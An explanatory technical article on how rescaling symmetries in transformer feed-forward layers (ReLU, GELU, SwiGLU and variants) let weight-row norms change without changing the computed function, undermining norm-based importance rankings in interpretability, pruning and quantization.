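# Rescaling symmetry in transformer feed-forward layers and the norm of a weight row as a measure of importance

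## What is a feed-forward row, and why would anyone rank rows by their norm?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), alternating between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Feed-forward layers usually hold most of a model's weights, so anyone who wants to shrink a model or find out how it works must decide which parts of those layers matter. A simple way to decide is to look at how large the weights are, but a rescaling symmetry complicates this. In many architectures, you can multiply one set of a unit's weights by some number and divide another set by the same number without changing what the layer computes.

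### The layer and its matrices

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer keeps for each token. Each attention and feed-forward layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it.

Write n for the number of coordinates in the residual stream, which researchers call channels. Before a feed-forward layer reads the stream, a normalization layer (LayerNorm or its simpler relative RMSNorm) brings the vector to a standard size. Call the result x, a column of n numbers. The plain feed-forward layer then computes

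y = D σ(Ux + b) + a

Here U is the up projection, a matrix with m rows and n columns, and D is the down projection, with n rows and m columns. The bias vectors b and a are constants learned along with the matrices. The activation function σ acts on each of the m intermediate numbers separately. ReLU, the simplest choice, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GELU, a smooth variant, multiplies each number z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

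Each of the m intermediate coordinates is a hidden unit, which much of the literature calls a neuron. Hidden unit i reads x through row i of U, written uᵢ, and writes to the residual stream through column i of D, written dᵢ. The layer's output is therefore a sum over hidden units:

y = Σᵢ σ(uᵢ·x + bᵢ) dᵢ + a

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) uses the same equation for copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The medium-sized version has 1,024 channels and 24 layers of 4,096 hidden units each, or 98,304 hidden units in all.

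A toy layer with two channels, three hidden units, ReLU and no biases is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let x = (2, 1), and let the units have these weights:

- unit 1: u₁ = (3, 4), d₁ = (0.1, 0)
- unit 2: u₂ = (1, 0), d₂ = (1, 2)
- unit 3: u₃ = (−1, 1), d₃ = (5, 1)

The three dot products with x are 10, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns the last into 0. Unit 1 writes 10 × (0.1, 0) = (1, 0), unit 2 writes 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4), and unit 3 writes nothing. The layer adds their sum, (3, 4), to the residual stream.

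Many newer models, Meta's Llama family among them, use a gated layer instead. The common version, SwiGLU, has a third matrix G of the same shape as U and usually no biases:

y = D (Swish(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-wise multiplication, and Swish(z) is z divided by 1 + e⁻ᶻ, another smooth variant of ReLU. Each hidden unit now has two sets of input weights, a gate row g and an up row u, and each row produces a number. The layer applies Swish to the gate value, multiplies the result by the up value, and adds d times that product to its output. If unit 1 of the toy layer has a gate row of (1, 0), its gate value is 2, and Swish(2) is about 1.76. The up value is still 10, so the unit contributes 17.6 × (0.1, 0), or roughly (1.76, 0).

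### Two things called a row

A "row" of a feed-forward layer can mean a row of U or a row of D. A row of U belongs to one hidden unit and has one entry per residual-stream channel. A row of D belongs to one channel and contains the weight with which each hidden unit writes to that channel. In the toy layer, the up row of unit 1 is (3, 4), and the first row of D is (0.1, 1, 5).

| Name | Where it sits | Entries | Belongs to |
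|---|---|---|---|
| Up row, u | row of U | n | one hidden unit |
| Gate row, g | row of G (gated layers only) | n | one hidden unit |
| Down column, d | column of D | n | one hidden unit |
| Output row | row of D | m | one residual-stream channel |

These names hold only under the convention used here, in which vectors are columns and matrices multiply them from the left. PyTorch's standard linear layer stores its weights this way. GPT-2's original code and TransformerLens, a library popular with interpretability researchers, store the transpose, so a hidden unit's output weights are a row there. Gurnee and colleagues also transpose the down projection, so that they can refer to a hidden unit's input row and output row. Two results about "row norms" may therefore concern different sets of weights, and it helps to check which ones before comparing them.

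### Norm, ablation and causal importance

The norm of a row, here always the Euclidean norm, is its length as a vector, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the toy layer, the up rows have norms 5, 1 and about 1.41, and the down columns have norms 0.1, about 2.24 and about 5.10. The two sets of norms rank the units differently, with unit 1 first by its up row and last by its down column. Unit 3 has the largest down-column norm but contributes nothing to the output on this input.

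People usually hope a norm will show how much the model depends on a unit. Ablation tests this directly by disabling a component and running the model without it. To ablate a hidden unit, a researcher sets its intermediate value to zero, or sometimes to its average over many texts. Ablating an output row stops the layer's hidden units from writing to one channel. The causal importance of a unit or row is how much the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rises when a researcher removes that component or scales it down. Causal importance depends on the text used for the test. It can also mislead when two units do the same job, because removing either one may barely raise the loss, while removing both may raise it sharply.

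Ablating each hidden unit of the medium GPT-2 separately takes 98,304 passes over a body of text, one per unit. Row norms can be computed from the weight file alone.

### Why large weights should matter more

Ranking rows by norm has a reasonable justification. A single weight w contributes w times its input to a sum, so deleting the weight changes the sum by that amount. If the inputs are similar in size and the rest of the network is about equally sensitive to each sum, deleting the smallest weights does the least harm. The same reasoning applies to rows. The dot product u·x can be no larger than the norm of u times the norm of x, so for x of a standard size, an up row with a small norm can only produce small values. A down column with a small norm can only turn a given value into a small contribution to the layer's output. Each of these statements is true when everything else is held fixed,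 and most of the problems with ranking by norm come from that condition.

Researchers used weight size as a measure of importance long before transformers. In 1989, Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla described deleting the smallest weights and then retraining as a reasonable first strategy. They proposed a better one, Optimal Brain Damage, which uses second derivatives of the loss to estimate how much the loss would rise if a given weight were set to zero. The simpler strategy, now called magnitude pruning, remained in use because it needs so little computation. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues used it to cut the parameters of AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. Hao Li and colleagues then extended the idea from single weights to groups. They ranked the filters of image networks, which play roughly the same role as up rows in a feed-forward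 layer, by the sum of their absolute weights.

These successes are weaker evidence about importance than they seem, because Han's procedure retrained the network after pruning, and retraining can repair the damage from a poor choice of what to delete. A method may work well for compression and still be a poor way to judge what a particular unit does.

Interpretability researchers nonetheless adopted this intuition. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and looked for "universal" hidden units, which respond to the same inputs in every model. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in one medium-sized model passed their threshold. These units tended to have large weights compared with others in the same layer. Training included weight decay, which keeps shrinking all weights a little, so Gurnee and colleagues infer that units whose weights stay large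 are important. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, also start from unusually high norm when they describe "entropy neurons", hidden units that adjust how confident the model's predictions are. These neurons work by changing the scale that the final LayerNorm applies, which in effect shrinks the scores of all tokens. Even when a large norm does mark a unit worth studying, we can't tell from the norm what the unit does.

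Gurnee and colleagues scored each unit by the squared norm of its input weights plus the squared norm of its output weights. Using both is better than using one, but rescaling can still change the score without changing the layer's output. In the toy layer the scores are 25.01, 6 and 28, which puts unit 2 last. Multiplying u₂ by 10 and dividing d₂ by 10 raises the dot product from 2 to 20 and changes the down column to (0.1, 0.2), so unit 2 still writes (2, 4). Its score is now 100.05, the highest of the three. Removing it does the same damage as before, because the rescaled layer matches the original both with the unit and without it. So norm can be a sound guide to importance only if something about training rules out most of these equivalent versions.

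### The "an" neuron

The same problem came up in 2023 in the comments under a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety research first appears. In the post, Miller and Neo investigated what makes GPT-2 Large predict "an" instead of "a". Given a prompt about picking fruit from a pear tree and then from an apple tree, the model assigned "an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an".

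They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Copying the output of feed-forward layer 31 from the apple run into the lemon run recovered 49% of the difference between the runs in how strongly the model favored "an" over "a". Copying only hidden unit 892 in that layer recovered 50%. In a larger collection of text, about 10 million tokens, the model also predicted "an" more often when this unit fired more strongly.

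To explain the effect, Miller and Neo took the dot product of the unit's down column, which holds its output weights, with the vector that represents the token "an". They called the result congruence. GPT-2 scores each candidate next token by a dot product with that token's vector, so a unit whose down column points toward "an" raises that token's score. Unit 892 had by far the highest congruence with "an" of any unit in the model. Miller and Neo then used congruence to search for pairs of a unit and a token in which each was the other's strongest match.

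A dot product equals the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so ranking hidden units by congruence with a fixed token partly ranks them by the norm of their down columns. One commenter asked why the post did not use cosine similarity, which ignores length. The commenter wrote that the scale of a unit's output vector seemed fairly arbitrary, "since you can always scale the input instead".

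One of the post's authors replied that cosine similarity could also mislead. If two units point in exactly the direction of "an" and one has output weights 100 times larger, that unit will have 100 times the effect on the score. The author did not see why scaling the input mattered, since LayerNorm fixes the size of the layer's input. But the 100-fold claim assumes that both units fire equally strongly. LayerNorm standardizes the vector that all the units share, and each up row then multiplies that vector by weights of its own size. As the commenter explained, scaling the input weights up and the output weights down by the same factor leaves the product unchanged.

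Neo called the point fair and suggested weighting congruence by the average of the squared input weights, but this overcorrects. Multiplying a unit's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 does not change the layer's output. Congruence falls tenfold, however, and the average square rises a hundredfold, so the weighted score rises tenfold. Using the square root of the average would make the two factors cancel.

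Much of the original finding still holds despite the objection. The patching result does not depend on how a unit's scale is divided between input and output. Neither does the observation that unit 892 matches "an" better than it matches any other token, because rescaling one down column multiplies all of that unit's congruences by the same number. The objection does apply to comparisons between units, including the claim that 892 matches "an" far better than any other unit does, and therefore to half of the matching test in the search.

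In a further reply, a commenter agreed that looking at output weights alone seemed "a bit misguided", but was unsure how far the criticism applied, for three reasons. First, training with an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of squared weights to the loss, should favor versions of the model in which the input and output norms are equal. Second, LayerNorm has a learned multiplier for each channel, called its gain, which can also hold the scale, and the commenter thought the penalty does not apply to it. Third, GPT-2 uses GELU rather than ReLU, so moving scale between the input and output weights changes what the layer computes.

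The GELU point is correct, so the objection does not hold exactly for the model under discussion. In gated layers, however, the up value never passes through the nonlinearity, so the exchange between u and d is exact again. The L2 penalty would give norms a meaning that the layer's equation does not, provided that training reaches the predicted balance. But the remark about the gain suggests that the same scale can move into parameters nobody is measuring.

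## Which rescalings leave the layer's output unchanged?

The activation function σ determines whether a hidden unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the layer's output. In a plain layer, a unit with up row u, bias b and down column d contributes σ(z)d to the output, where z = u·x + b. Multiplying u and b by c changes z to cz. If σ(cz) = kσ(z) for every z, with a k that depends only on c, then dividing d by k restores the original contribution. If the required k varies with z, no rescaling of d can compensate, because the unit uses the same d for every token.

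Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) begin their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, with a layer that has no activation function. For any invertible m × m matrix A, you can replace U by AU and D by DA⁻¹ without changing the layer's output, because A⁻¹ and A cancel. Since A can mix rows, even the direction of an up row is arbitrary, so it makes little sense to ask which hidden unit matters.

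An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately removes most of this freedom. You can still reorder the hidden units. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) points out that in gated layers the gate rows, up rows and down columns must then move together, and that rotating hidden units into one another changes the output. So the hidden units of a real transformer are fairly well defined, and the remaining freedom is mainly in the scale of their weights.

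### ReLU and squared ReLU

For any c above zero, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so k is simply c:

ReLU(cu·x + cb) (d/c) = ReLU(u·x + b) d

The unit's bias has to scale with the up row, because otherwise the point at which the unit starts to fire would move. The layer's output bias a stays the same, because the layer adds it after computing the hidden units' contributions. The earlier rescaling of unit 2 in the toy layer was this exchange with c = 10.

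A negative c changes the layer's output. With c = −1, the value of unit 1 in the toy layer changes from 10 to −10, and ReLU turns that into 0. The unit now outputs 0 on every input where its output used to be positive. *Neural Mechanics* (2020), a paper on how symmetries constrain training, finds that the same exchange works for positive c at every hidden unit whose activation function is continuous and equals its own slope times its input. This class includes leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to 0.

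The algebra proves this, but Terin (2026) also checked it numerically in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*. The paper trained a ReLU network with 20 hidden units to fit a curve, then rescaled the units by random positive factors 200 times. The average change in the output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error in double precision.

Squared ReLU applies ReLU and squares the result. Its output grows with the square of c, so the down column has to shrink by the same amount:

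ReLU(cu·x + cb)² (d/c²) = ReLU(u·x + b)² d

*Noether* (2021) states the general rule. If a unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by c, and the activation function turns that factor into cᵖ, then dividing the next layer's weights for that unit by cᵖ leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the toy layer used squared ReLU. Unit 2 would have the value 2² = 4 and write (4, 8). Tripling its up row would raise the value to 36, so its down column would have to be divided by 9 to compensate. The up row's norm would then be 3 times as large and the down column's norm a ninth as large, so their product would fall to a third of its original value, whereas with ordinary ReLU it would stay the same.

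### What GELU breaks, and what it rescues

GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At z = 1, doubling the input and halving the output changes the result from 0.841 to GELU(2)/2 = 0.977, an increase of 16%. At z = 3, the same rescaling changes the result by only about 0.1%. The correction that d would need therefore depends on the input.

No factor other than 1 works for GELU. If GELU(cz) = kGELU(z) for all z, then dividing by z gives cΦ(cz) = kΦ(z). As z approaches zero, both values of Φ approach one half, so k must equal c. That leaves Φ(cz) = Φ(z), and since Φ is strictly increasing, c must be 1.

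The error stays bounded as c grows, though, because GELU(cz)/c moves from GELU(z) toward ReLU(z), and those two curves are never more than about 0.17 apart. Even multiplying a GELU unit's up row and bias by a million and dividing its down column by a million would shift the unit's value, measured on its original scale, by at most about 0.17 on any input. That error is small for a unit that usually reaches 5 when it fires but large for one that rarely exceeds 0.3, and small errors in thousands of units can add up.

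The change in output from shrinking the up row has no such limit. As c approaches zero, GELU(cz)/c approaches z/2, so the unit's output moves from about 10 toward 5 when z = 10, and from nearly 0 toward −5 when z = −10.

With GELU, the length of the up row affects the function because it sets how sharply the unit switches on. A long row makes the unit behave almost like ReLU, and a short one makes it nearly linear. But sharpness is not the same as importance. A GELU unit with an up-row norm of 100 and a down column of zeros adds nothing to the layer's output, so removing it does no damage. Two units with identical up rows and biases, but down columns of length 0.01 and 10, write vectors whose sizes differ by a factor of 1,000. A unit that switches very sharply may also fire on only one token in a million. Using the norm as a measure of importance therefore requires a further argument that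 links it to the loss, which the shape of GELU doesn't provide.

### In gated layers the up row is free, and so is its sign

In a SwiGLU layer a hidden unit contributes Swish(g·x)(u·x)d, and a factor c on the up row comes straight out:

Swish(g·x) (cu·x) (d/c) = Swish(g·x) (u·x) d

This holds for every c except zero. Ding (2026) explains in *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* that the exchange is exact only because the gate stays untouched and the layer is linear in the up value. The *SwiGLU* page in the specification of ONNX, a standard format for exchanging models, likewise labels the up value the "linear (value) input". Ding also rescaled a small trained model this way and found no change in its loss beyond rounding error.

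For Llama-style layers with biases, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) states that the up bias scales with the up row, while the gate and output biases stay fixed. The symmetry is exact for any gate function, so GeGLU, which uses GELU for the gate, has it even though a plain GELU layer does not.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also allows negative factors. It states the rule for any invertible diagonal matrix, which means one nonzero factor of either sign for each hidden unit. In unit 1 of the toy layer, whose gate row is (1, 0), setting c = −1 changes the up row to (−3, −4) and the down column to (−0.1, 0). The up value is now −10 and the gate still contributes 1.76, so the unit writes −17.6 × (−0.1, 0), or (1.76, 0), as before.

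This matters for anyone who interprets a unit by the direction of its down column. Miller and Neo treated a unit whose down column points toward the vector for "an" as one that promotes "an". In a ReLU layer that inference is safe, because the unit's value is never negative. It mostly holds in GPT-2 too, because GPT-2 uses GELU, whose negative values only go down to −0.17. In a SwiGLU layer, the same unit may have a down column pointing toward "an" or directly away from it, depending on an arbitrary choice of sign, so researchers have to check the sign of the up value on real text to tell which tokens the unit promotes.

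Tanh, an activation function common in older networks, allows a sign flip but not a change of size, the reverse of ReLU. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of both a neuron's input weights and its output weights leaves the output unchanged. Zhao and colleagues list this sign flip as tanh's only symmetry of this type. In a SwiGLU layer, the up row can change in both size and sign if the down column compensates.

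### The gate row is almost free in places

Swish, also called SiLU, has the same form as GELU, with s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in place of Φ(z), so the same argument shows that no rescaling of the gate row is exact. For example, if you make a gate row four times as long and divide the down column by four, the unit's contribution to the layer's output grows by 34% on an input whose gate value was 1, because SiLU(1) is 0.731 and SiLU(4)/4 is 0.982.

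How much goes wrong depends heavily on the size of the gate value. Doubling a gate value and halving the result gives the following:

| Original gate value z | SiLU(z) | SiLU(2z)/2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.055 | +5% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | +20% |
| 4 | 3.928 | 3.999 | +2% |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.119 | −56% in size |

The error is small near zero because SiLU is close to the straight line z/2 there, and scaling the input of a linear function scales its output by the same factor. It is also small for large positive values, where SiLU is close to ReLU, which scales in the same way. The difference still matters in design. *nGPT* (2024) describes a transformer that keeps its vectors at unit length. Dot products between random unit vectors are tiny, around 0.025 in a model with 1,024 channels, so SiLU would have done little more than halve its input. The design multiplies the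 gate values by the square root of the number of channels to make SiLU nonlinear again. If SiLU's output scaled exactly with its input, this step would only have multiplied the output by a constant.

The *nGPT* appendix also gives the minimum of SiLU as about −0.278. By the symmetry of the curve, 0.278 is also the largest gap between SiLU and ReLU. Lengthening the gate row and shortening the down column by the same factor therefore shifts the gate's effective contribution by at most 0.28, however large the factor. The layer multiplies this shift by the up value, so it can still matter.

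If the designers replace SiLU with ReLU, the gate row gains an exact symmetry of its own for positive factors. If they remove the nonlinearity altogether, the result is a bilinear layer, in which all three sets of weights can trade scale:

(ag·x)(bu·x)(d/(ab)) = (g·x)(u·x)d

Here a and b can be any nonzero numbers, so each hidden unit has two free scales instead of one. Flipping the signs of any two of the three vectors leaves the output unchanged.

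The gate row can also be rescaled if the constant α in the ONNX definition, z·s(αz), is allowed to change. Multiplying the gate row by c and dividing α by c makes the gate's output exactly c times as large, and dividing the down column by c cancels this. Most models fix α at 1, which rules out this rescaling. But α differs between some models, which affects comparisons of their gate norms. With α = 1.702, the value OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, a gate row of norm 1 switches as sharply as a gate row of norm 1.702 in a model that uses ordinary SiLU.

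### Which models have which symmetry

GPT-2 and other early GPT models used plain GELU. Model builders have since largely moved to SwiGLU, which Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* attributes to Swish taking slightly less compute. As a result, most of GPT-2's successors have the exact symmetry, which is absent from GPT-2 itself, where much of the work on individual hidden units began.

| Activation | Rescaling with unchanged output | Allowed factors | Example models |
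|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | u and b times c, d divided by c | c > 0 | OPT |
| Squared ReLU | u and b times c, d divided by c² | c > 0 | Nemotron-4 |
| GELU | none | only c = 1 | GPT-2, Pythia |
| SwiGLU | u times c, d divided by c | c ≠ 0 | Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 |
| GeGLU | u times c, d divided by c | c ≠ 0 | Gemma |
| SwiGLU with clamp and added 1 | as SwiGLU, with an adjusted up bias | only while up values stay inside the clamp | gpt-oss |
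| Bilinear | g times a, u times b, d divided by ab | a, b ≠ 0 | small research models |

Plain activation functions are still in use. vLLM, a program for running open models, supports squared ReLU and a newer function called xIELU alongside GELU and SiLU. For positive inputs, xIELU adds a multiple of z² to a multiple of z. Multiplying z by a positive c multiplies the first term by c² and the second by c, so xIELU has no exact rescaling either.

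OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a version of SwiGLU that *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls "unconventional, including clamping and a residual connection". According to LLM Compressor's *gpt oss* page, which documents a reimplementation, each hidden unit clamps its gate and up values at a limit of 7, multiplies the gate value by s(1.702 × gate), and multiplies the result by the up value plus 1. The code in Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b-int4-g64-AutoRound / modeling_gpt_oss.py* clamps the up value between −7 and 7 but gives the gate only an upper limit.

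The symmetry still holds in gpt-oss despite the added 1, because the up bias can be adjusted to compensate. The unit uses u·x + b + 1. Multiplying the up row u by c and changing the bias from b to c(b + 1) − 1 multiplies this whole quantity by c, and dividing d by c then restores the output. This works for negative c too. In a layer without biases, the added 1 would break the symmetry, since multiplying u by c does not multiply the 1.

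The clamp can break this symmetry. Suppose a unit has an up value of 4, so the layer uses 5, and we rescale it with c = 2. The new up value should be 9, so that the layer uses 10 and the halved down column makes the result equivalent to 5 again. But the clamp cuts 9 to 7, so the layer uses 8 and the result is equivalent to 4. Shrinking is safer. With c between 0 and 1, the rescaled unit matches the original on every input where the original up value was inside the limits. Whether a unit in gpt-oss has a usable symmetry therefore depends on how large its up values get on real text. If they never come near 7, the unit can in practice be rescaled as freely as one in Llama, at least over a limited range of c.

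Microsoft's code for Phi-3-small clamps the linear branch and adds 1 in the same way. A Hugging Face user, brwang, asked about that code in *custom GEGLU implementation*. vLLM's *swiglu oai* page includes a function with the same kind of constants in its code for MiniMax M3, which suggests that M3 also uses the gpt-oss form, perhaps with different values.

An activation's name is an unreliable guide to whether a model has the exact symmetry. OpenAI calls the activation SwiGLU in its model card, while NVIDIA calls it QuickGELU with gated linear units on its *gpt oss* page. Both names fit, because z·s(1.702z) is a Swish function that closely approximates GELU. Neither name indicates the clamp, so it is safer to check the model's code.

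### How many free scales, and how exact in practice

A ReLU or SwiGLU layer has one free scale per hidden unit, and you can choose each scale independently. The small Llama-style model that Ding studied has 6 layers of 1,376 hidden units, so it has 8,256 free scales. Each unit has 1,536 weights, 512 in each of its three vectors, and only one degree of freedom among them is redundant. This is a tiny share of the parameters, but it is enough to give every up row any positive norm.

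Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, notes that the training loss is flat along each of these rescaling directions, so the data don't determine how the scale is split. For a ReLU pair, the function depends on the product of the two norms but not on their ratio.

Some networks can be changed in other ways without affecting the output. If two ReLU units have the same up row and bias, the output depends only on the sum of their down columns, so you can move weight from one column to the other. If a ReLU unit never fires, you can change its up row in many ways without any effect. Zhao and colleagues report a 2020 proof by Petzka and colleagues that, for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, reordering and positive rescaling are otherwise the only symmetries, as long as no two units switch on at the same boundary. A ReLU layer therefore has at least one free scale per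 unit, and usually no other freedom besides reordering.

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but models store rounded numbers. A common format, BF16, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so multiplying a weight by 3 and rounding the result can introduce an error of up to about 0.4%. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it is exact unless the result is too large or too small for the format. Flipping the sign is also exact, since it changes a single bit.

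Even then, the output may not be identical, because the software may add up the terms in a different order. In *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, Koike-Akino (2026) therefore tested the stored model directly, after searching for rearrangements of a trained model's weights that compress better. The search allowed SwiGLU rescalings by powers of two, reorderings of hidden units and similar changes in the attention layers. On SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, it saved 14,416 bytes from a compressed file of about 208 million bytes. The new weights passed the strict test, which required exactly zero output error on every sampled input.

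The saving is negligible, but the restriction to powers of two is a minor limitation if the aim is to change a norm. Some power of two will always bring an up row's norm to within a factor of about 1.41 of any target within the format's range.

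## How far can rescaling change a ranking by norm?

In a layer with an exact rescaling symmetry, you can rank the nonzero up rows in any order by norm, or make all their norms equal, without changing the layer's output. Suppose the up rows have nonzero norms r₁, ..., rₘ and you want them to have norms t₁, ..., tₘ, which can be any positive numbers. For each hidden unit i, multiply the up row by cᵢ = tᵢ/rᵢ and divide the down column by cᵢ. The up row now has norm cᵢrᵢ = tᵢ, and the unit's contribution to the output is unchanged.

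The same argument works for squared ReLU if you divide the down column by cᵢ², but it doesn't work for plain GELU.

Modest factors can put the rows in any order. If the longest up row in a layer is ten times as long as the shortest, factors between about 0.3 and 3.2 are enough, because they can bring all the norms so close to a single value that tiny differences determine the order. If the factors must be powers of two, BF16's range is too narrow to produce every possible order of a thousand units, but you can still move any one unit to the top or bottom of the ranking.

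### A two-unit example

Take a ReLU layer with two channels, no biases and two hidden units:

- unit A: u = (1, 0), d = (0, 4)
- unit B: u = (0, 2), d = (1, 0)

B has the larger up-row norm, 2 to A's 1. Multiplying A's up row by 3 and dividing its down column by 3 changes their norms to 3 and 4/3, so A now has the larger up-row norm, 3 to B's 2. On the input (1, 1), A had the value 1 and wrote (0, 4) before the rescaling. It now has the value 3 and writes 3 × (0, 4/3), which is again (0, 4). B writes (2, 0) in both versions.

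Pruning the unit with the smaller up row deletes A from the original layer and B from the rescaled one. On this input, deleting A changes the output by 4 and deleting B changes it by 2, so the two layers no longer compute the same function after pruning.

Ranking by down columns has the same problem, since you can instead choose the factors to give those columns any norms. But you can't choose both rankings freely. A's two norms multiply to 4 and B's to 2, and rescaling doesn't change these products, so B can never rank above A by both norms at once.

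The score that Gurnee and colleagues used, the sum of the two squared norms, is only slightly more constrained. If a unit's two norms multiply to p, rescaling can give it any score from 2p upward, and the score is 2p when the norms are equal. You can therefore rank the units in any order by giving them all scores above the largest of these minimums.

Measures of a whole matrix can change just as much. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, point out that rescaling a ReLU layer can make both of its matrices arbitrarily large at once. In the example, you could multiply A's up row by 1,000, divide B's by 1,000, and make the opposite changes to the down columns. The up projection would then have a row of norm 1,000, and the down projection would have a column of norm 1,000. This rescaling also pushes the stable rank of both matrices toward 1. Stable rank is a rough count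 of the directions a matrix uses substantially, so a researcher could mistake a rescaled layer for one that does only one thing.

### Output rows can change places too

An output row holds one weight from every hidden unit, so no single factor controls its norm. If Dⱼᵢ is the weight with which unit i writes to channel j, the squared norm of output row j after rescaling is

Σᵢ Dⱼᵢ² / cᵢ²

Each unit's factor changes the weight of one term in this sum for every output row, so rescaling affects two rows differently if they rely on different units.

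Suppose the down matrix is

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Squared norm of row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Multiplying the up row of unit 1 by 3 and dividing its down column by 3 changes the output rows to (1, 1) and (1/3, 2), with squared norms of 2 and about 4.11. Channel 2 now has the larger output row, although the layer's output to each channel is unchanged.

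Output rows have less freedom than up rows. If every weight in one output row is larger in absolute value than the matching weight in another, the first row keeps the larger norm under every rescaling. Some orders are impossible even when no row is larger than another in every entry. With the rows (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), the third can never have the largest norm, because its squared norm is always less than the average of the other two. In a layer with thousands of hidden units, however, one row will almost never exceed another in every entry, so some choice of factors reverses the order of nearly any two output rows.

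### What rescaling can't change

Rescaling multiplies a unit's whole up row by one number. The row keeps its direction, except that a negative factor in a gated layer reverses it. The ratios between weights in the row stay the same, so the largest weight by absolute size remains the largest. The cosine of the angle between two up rows can change only in sign. The same is true of down columns. In a SwiGLU layer, rescaling doesn't change the gate row at all, including its norm.

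Rescaling preserves none of these properties for output rows, because it can change each entry in a row by a different factor. In the example above, the cosine between the two output rows rises from 0.71 to 0.81. Using a factor of 6 instead of 3 would change the first row from (3, 1) to (0.5, 1), making its second weight larger than its first.

Magnitude pruning that deletes the smallest tenth of the weights in each up row will therefore remove the same weights in every rescaled version of the layer, but pruning that compares weights across a whole matrix, or along an output row, may remove different ones.

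### Magnitude pruning on a rescaled network

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, measured how much damage rescaling can do. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with ReLU activations, on the labeled photographs of ImageNet-1k. They then compared two rules for deleting weights, magnitude pruning and path-magnitude pruning. The second uses a score that rescaling does not change.

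In some runs, Gonon and colleagues rescaled the trained ResNet-18 before pruning it. The network consists mostly of blocks with two convolutional layers, and a channel between the two layers corresponds to a hidden unit. For each of these channels, they picked a factor of 1, 128 or 4,096 at random, then multiplied the weights into the channel by that factor and divided the weights out of it by the same amount. They also adjusted the normalization layer in between so that the network's output stayed the same.

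After pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their values after the first 5 epochs (passes through the training images) and trained for another 85 epochs. The reset discards the rescaled values, so rescaling could affect the final accuracy only by changing which weights the rule deleted.

| Weights deleted | Magnitude, original weights | Magnitude, rescaled weights | Path-magnitude, either version |
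|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.0% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| 20% | 69.0% | 68.7% | 68.8% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| 60% | 68.2% | 57.5% | 67.9% |
| 80% | 66.5% | 15.8% | 66.0% |

The unpruned network classified 67.7% of the test images correctly. On the original weights, the two rules gave accuracies within half a percentage point of each other at every pruning level. Rescaling barely affected magnitude pruning at 10% and 20%, but it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points at 40% and by 50.7 points at 80%.

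A likely explanation is that dividing a channel's outgoing weights by 4,096 sends them to the bottom of the ranking. Magnitude pruning then deletes nearly all of them, which cuts the channel off from the next layer. Pruning keeps the channel's enlarged incoming weights, even though they no longer affect the output. Retraining can make up for losing some channels but not most of them.

The rescaling factors in this experiment are extreme, so it gives little idea of how badly magnitude pruning does on weights as training leaves them. On those weights, magnitude pruning was slightly ahead of path-magnitude pruning at every pruning level. It should have done much worse if training had left the scales of ResNet-18's channels anything like as random as Gonon and colleagues made them. They also tested an image network, and a transformer's scales could be more or less even than ResNet-18's.

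### Quantization tools rescale real models

Engineers rescale hidden units when they compress models by quantization, which stores each weight as a small integer times a step size that many weights share. The largest weight in a group usually sets the step size, so a row of small weights can lose most of its detail. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a matrix in which one channel's weights run from −128 to 128 and another's stay between −0.5 and 0.5. With 8-bit integers and a shared step size, every weight in the second channel becomes 0.

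Their remedy, cross-layer equalization, uses the rescaling symmetry of ReLU. If r is the largest absolute weight going into a unit and q is the largest coming out, the method multiplies the incoming weights by √(q/r) and divides the outgoing weights by the same number. The largest absolute weight in each set is then √(rq).

Each vector in the two-unit example has only one nonzero weight, so r and q are the norms. Equalization changes A's norms from 1 and 4 to 2 and 2, and B's from 2 and 1 to about 1.41 and 1.41. The up row with the larger norm is B's before equalization and A's afterwards.

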